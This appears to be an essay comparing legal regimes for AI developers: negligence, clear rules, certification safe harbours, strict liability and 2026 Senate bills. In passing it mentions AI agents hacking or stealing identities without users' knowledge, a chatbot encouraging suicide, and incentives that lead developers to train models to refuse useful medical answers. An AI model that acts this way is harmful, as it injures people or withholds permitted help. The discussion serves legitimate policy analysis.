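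Suppose a rule on how chatbots must respond to suicidal teenagers costs $20 million more to research and draft than a general duty to act reasonably. If the rule saves $500,000 in legal and expert advice each time a developer releases a model, it pays for itself after 40 releases. Ten developers with four major releases each per year would reach 40 in a year. A rule on the tests an autonomous agent must pass might cost the same to write but be obsolete within six months, after only 20 releases.

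Some legal thresholds have quickly become outdated. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds based on a model's characteristics would not have covered the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier.

Legal fees are a small part of the stakes, though. A more important benefit of a rule is that developers know what it requires when they choose their precautions. In the earlier worked example, a known standard of $100 million would stop a moderately uncertain firm from taking too much care and a very uncertain one from taking too little. Both improvements require legislators to choose the right level. A badly chosen rule leads all developers to make the same mistake, whereas developers guessing at a vague standard will at least make different ones.

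### How a standard becomes predictable

A vague standard can become clearer without new legislation. When an appeals court decides whether a precaution was necessary, lower courts in that state follow the decision. This process is slow because a jury's verdict sets no precedent and, as Ball points out, very few tort cases reach trial.

Judges can also turn the standard into a fixed rule too early. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the Supreme Court held that a driver who could not otherwise tell whether a train was coming had to stop and get out to look. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), it dropped this as a general requirement, because a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to the car. Level crossings had hardly changed in those seven years, whereas an AI model may be obsolete before a court hears the first appeal over it.

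Industry custom can settle expectations sooner. A developer that skips a test all its rivals run will struggle to defend the omission. Following custom is a weaker defence, because a court can find the custom itself inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

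Courts have traditionally given more weight to custom when judging doctors than when judging other defendants. Ramakrishnan notes that Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have suggested a professional standard of care for AI developers, modelled on medical malpractice. If courts deferred to AI developers' customs in the same way, developers could predict verdicts more easily. But a few companies would then have more influence over their own obligations, and their customs would lack the long experience on which medical practice is based.

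Companies' published commitments are another source of evidence. In 2023 leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, so they can't easily call such testing impractical. Courts usually let juries see a company's own policies but don't treat them as the legal standard, because doing so would punish companies for ambitious policies. The frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require will let juries compare several developers' promises, though this will help only if some of the promises are specific.

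Legislation can also settle part of the standard. In most states, a company that breaks a safety statute is negligent if it causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. Obeying the statute is evidence of care but doesn't prove it. A clear rule therefore usually sets a minimum, and a company that meets it can still be found negligent.

### A required minimum plus liability

Steven Shavell showed in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) why combining liability with safety regulation can work better than using either alone. Regulators do not know how dangerous each firm is, so a single requirement will be too strict for some firms and too lenient for others. Firms know more about their own risks, but they have too little reason to act on that knowledge if they expect to pay for only part of the harm.

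Suppose a regulator cannot tell which of two developers is low-risk and which is high-risk. A developer that spends $x million on care still causes expected harm of $2,500/x million if it is low-risk and $40,000/x million if it is high-risk. Liability is strict, but each developer expects to pay for only 36% of the harm it causes.

| Policy | Care at the low-risk developer ($ million) | Care at the high-risk developer ($ million) | Average cost of care and harm ($ million) |
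|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Liability alone | 30 | 120 | 283 |
| Best single requirement, no liability | 146 | 146 | 292 |
| Minimum of 50, plus liability | 50 | 120 | 277 |

Without liability, the regulator has to set a minimum that compromises between the two developers. Adding liability allows a much lower minimum, because the high-risk developer will then spend more than the minimum anyway. Shavell likewise found that a regulator should generally require less when liability is also in force.

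This gives legislators a reason to start with modest requirements for frontier AI and keep negligence law in place, since developers know far more about their models than officials do. But in the example, the strict requirement of $146 million becomes the best policy once less than about 28% of the harm is paid for. The law therefore has to rely mainly on regulation for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, even though regulators may know little about the danger.

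### When mistaken verdicts keep good products off the market

Shavell's model is about how much care firms take. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) asks whether firms will offer a product at all if courts make mistakes. It assumes that the public gains more from the product than the firm does, and that the government cannot pay the firm the difference. Its main example is a nuclear power plant, but the same reasoning applies to an AI model.

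Suppose a medical model would bring the public $60 million of benefits and its developer $8 million of profit. An accident would do $1 billion of damage. If the model is safe, the chance of an accident is 2% whatever the developer does. If it is dangerous, the chance is 10%, or 2% if the developer spends $30 million on an extra precaution. After an accident, a court can see whether the developer took the precaution but cannot tell whether the model was dangerous, so it finds developers that skipped the precaution liable half the time.

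Releasing the safe model without the precaution would produce $60 million in benefits and $20 million in expected harm. But the developer would expect to pay $10 million in damages, more than its profit, so it would drop the model.

A regulator could examine the model first and certify it as safe. If the regulator never certifies a dangerous model, the law should remove the developer's liability completely. If it sometimes does, the right level of damages is less obvious. The table shows what happens when safe and dangerous models both have a certificate and the court still finds liability half the time.

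| Damages after an accident | Safe model's expected damages | Dangerous model's expected damages | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $50 million | Neither |
| $200 million | $2 million | $10 million | Only the safe one |
| None | None | None | Both |

Reduced damages work best here because they keep the dangerous model off the market, where it would do $100 million of expected harm for $60 million of benefit. If the benefit were $120 million, even the dangerous model would do more good than harm without the precaution, so certification should remove liability altogether. Schwartzstein and Shleifer likewise conclude that, in general, certification should end liability only if the product would be worth having even from a careless firm.

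American law is divided on whether federal approval of a product protects its maker from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval blocks many lawsuits over medical devices, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it allowed a suit over an approved drug. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think that blocking suits might be efficient for some drugs with very large benefits, but not for cars or aeroplanes.

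Experience with vaccines suggests that liability does affect supply. Ramakrishnan cites Nora Freeman Engstrom's finding that research flourished and several new vaccines appeared after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability. Congress also created a separate programme to compensate injured people. Ball says an estimated 85% of its money reaches victims, compared with roughly half in tort cases.

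For AI, the argument supports full protection only where a careless release would still do more good than harm. A tool that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases may qualify, but an agent that could shut down a hospital's computers almost certainly doesn't. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also set aside firms that cannot pay damages. This omission weakens the case for protecting a developer from claims over a catastrophe.

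### Private certification in return for protection

Ball would leave certification to private organisations. A government commission would license several of them, and each developer could choose one or stay out of the scheme. Each organisation would publish technical standards and audit its developers every year. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, so the protection would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

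He argues partly that judges and juries with no particular expertise would otherwise write the standards, case by case, as accidents led to lawsuits. He also compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose providers are largely protected when customers use them to commit crimes. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can often recognise a dangerous request and refuse it, while a power company cannot tell which customers are planning a fraud.

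A safe harbour can induce developers to take more care than a vague standard does. The moderately uncertain developer in the worked example spends $122 million on care under the vague standard, but would accept a certificate requiring up to $133 million if certification removed all its liability. The inducement is weaker for a developer that expects to pay for only 20% of the harm. Its total costs are about $89 million, so it would turn down any certificate that required more.

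Certified developers may also do only what certification requires. Weil objects to prescriptive rules because they give firms little reason to exceed the requirements, and a certificate has the same defect. Ball's exception for gross negligence helps with obvious dangers that the certificate does not cover, but not with subtler ones.

Capture is a bigger worry, because developers would choose their own certifier and might all choose the most lenient. Ball replies that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $400 million. The developer will avoid that certifier only if choosing it adds more than five percentage points to the yearly chance of revocation. Developers would also know that the commission may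 hesitate to expose several leading AI companies to lawsuits at once.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious the problem can be. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid routinely recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. When auditors were instead randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and subject to checks on their readings, they reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. Ball suggests other safeguards, including limits on how many of a certifier's staff can come from the industry, but under his proposal developers would still choose their certifier.

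Standards could also stop changing if certifiers settled on a checklist. Ball expects competition to prevent this, since a private organisation can change its tests without waiting for a legislature. That seems plausible for changes that make certification cheaper, but a certifier that added an expensive new test might lose clients to a rival.

He also describes weaker versions of the scheme, in which protection could apply only to incidents with, for example, less than $500 million of property damage, or could become a presumption of reasonable care that victims could try to rebut. The damage limit would keep developers liable for the largest disasters, whereas the failed Illinois shield would have protected them in those cases. A rebuttable presumption would give developers a reason to do more than the certificate requires when they knew it was inadequate, but it would also bring back some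 uncertainty.

### Audits in the White House accord

AI companies have also accepted audits in principle. On 29 September 2026, their executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for "layers of controls and audits", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At a Senate hearing the next day, the Democratic senator Andy Kim argued that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

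A voluntary accord cannot displace state negligence law, but it may change how juries apply that law. A plaintiff could cite the accord as evidence that audits are practical, and a developer that ignored its auditor's warning would be hard to defend. This gives developers a reason to act on what auditors find, but also to ask them narrow questions. The Gujarat results suggest that who selects and pays the auditors will matter a great deal.

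### Strict liability and the argument over reasonable care

Weil thinks courts consider too few of a defendant's choices when they judge reasonable care. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. He expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, checking whether they used established safety techniques but not whether they should have built that kind of system at all. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care, so it has to weigh those larger choices itself.

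According to Weil, strict liability also works when experts disagree about the danger, because legislators do not have to agree in advance on which precautions are necessary. It also has no standard of care that could differ from state to state.

In the worked example, a strictly liable firm spends $100√q million on care, where q is the share of harm it expects to pay for. The table compares this with the earlier figures for negligence.

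| Share of harm paid | Strict liability ($ million) | Negligence, standard deviation of 20 ($ million) | Negligence, standard deviation of 200 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 122 | 84 |
| 50% | 71 | 108 | 59 |
| 30% | 55 | 58 | 46 |
| 20% | 45 | 45 | 37 |

Strict liability leads to more care than an extremely vague negligence standard, whichever share of the harm in the table the developer expects to pay for. It leads to less care than a moderately vague standard when that share is half, because complying no longer lets the developer avoid liability. The comparison is slightly unfair to strict liability, which should raise the share because victims would not have to prove carelessness. If the share rose from 50% to 70%, the developer would spend $84 million on care.

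Much would remain uncertain, because courts would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which losses count and what they are worth. For example, a thief who used a model for one step of a fraud might have committed it without the model. Baker and Raskolnikov's analysis implies that random errors in the size of awards should have little effect on how much care a developer takes if it can pay them. But if courts wrongly rejected half of all valid claims for lack of proof, developers would have only half as much reason to take care. They would also still have a reason to avoid creating evidence that their models caused harm.

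### What strict liability might discourage

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a model answers a million questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers are worth $1 million to users but lead to $200,000 of expected harm, because a few people use them to hurt themselves. The developer earns $50,000. Under strict liability it loses $150,000 by answering, so it trains the model to refuse. Under a negligence rule, a court could find the answers justified by their public benefit, in which case the developer would owe nothing.

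The same problem arises with misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. It seems wrong to hold the developer liable for the theft just because its model taught programming well.

Weil and Shavell have each argued that governments should subsidise activities that benefit the public and keep strict liability for the harm those activities cause. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the developer lets the model do. A developer given a $1 billion grant would still lose $150,000 by having the model answer the medical questions. The government would have to pay for particular useful answers, which would take a great deal of expertise.

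A negligence standard protects useful answers only if developers trust courts to weigh the benefits correctly. Ramakrishnan concedes that legal costs and mistaken verdicts can make developers too cautious under negligence as well, though judges can reduce this by dismissing weak claims early. Weil thinks the fear of lost innovation is overstated because a technology as valuable as AI will still attract investment. This argument is a better response to concerns that companies will stop building models than to concerns about which questions the models will refuse.

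Legislators could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts are unlikely to impose it without legislation. Ramakrishnan explains that they generally apply it to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them. An influential restatement of tort law also excludes activities in common use, and dangerous capabilities may become common as more developers catch up.

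The disagreement is narrower when a model misbehaves on its own. Weil's Rhode Island bill would apply to an agent that steals identities without its user's knowledge, but not to the programming tutor, because in that case the user is the thief. Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that a family should recover damages without proving carelessness if a chatbot actively encouraged a suicide. Applying strict liability to a model's own wrongdoing and negligence to misuse would keep many of his examples out of strict liability, but courts would have to decide whether each case involved the model's wrongdoing or a user's misuse.

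Kahn warns that strict liability might also curtail open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for harm caused through a customer's product might prefer to run the product itself and keep the profit.

### The Senate's proposals

Senators from both parties called for more liability in autumn 2026, but most of their proposals keep a vague standard. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin had introduced the AI LEAD Act a year earlier. It would apply product liability to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, but would still hold developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care", as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

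After the agent attacks, Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face civil and criminal liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. A jury would still have to decide what safeguards were reasonable. The threat of prison might make executives more cautious than the threat of damages does, because they would have to serve the sentence themselves even if the company went bankrupt.

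Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown and a witness at Hawley's hearing on 30 September, went further. He recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI cyberattack, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The attack on Hugging Face would not have met that condition. Ohm also suggested letting victims of attacks by AI agents sue for their losses under federal computer-crime law, which would suit the Hugging Face case better.

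Other senators were considering a federal duty of care that officials could enforce before any harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). "Reasonable steps" is as vague as "reasonable care", but developers could not escape this duty by being untraceable or insolvent after a disaster. They would also find out sooner what officials expected. The bill's effect would depend heavily on whether it also overrode ordinary negligence suits.

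### Comparing the options

The table assumes that regulators have enough staff and expertise to enforce what the law requires.

| Option | Too much care | Too little care | Concealment | Lobbying | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules | Only if the rule asks too much | Likely once the rule is out of date | Falls if the rule requires tests and inspections | Moves to the wording of the rule | Easy if the rule depends on where training happens |
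| Required minimum plus negligence | Possible above the minimum | Least likely, if the minimum is adequate | Falls if inspectors can see test records | Continues over both the minimum and liability | Hard for products sold locally, easier for internal research |
| Certification with a safe harbour | Unlikely for the harms it covers | Likely if certifiers are lenient | Falls if auditors are independent | Moves to the choice and licensing of certifiers | Less tempting, because liability is lower |
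| Strict liability | Mostly in the form of withheld features | Likely if the developer expects to pay for little of the harm | Continues for evidence of causation | Strong pressure for caps and exemptions | Moving offices gains little, but risky products may be withdrawn |
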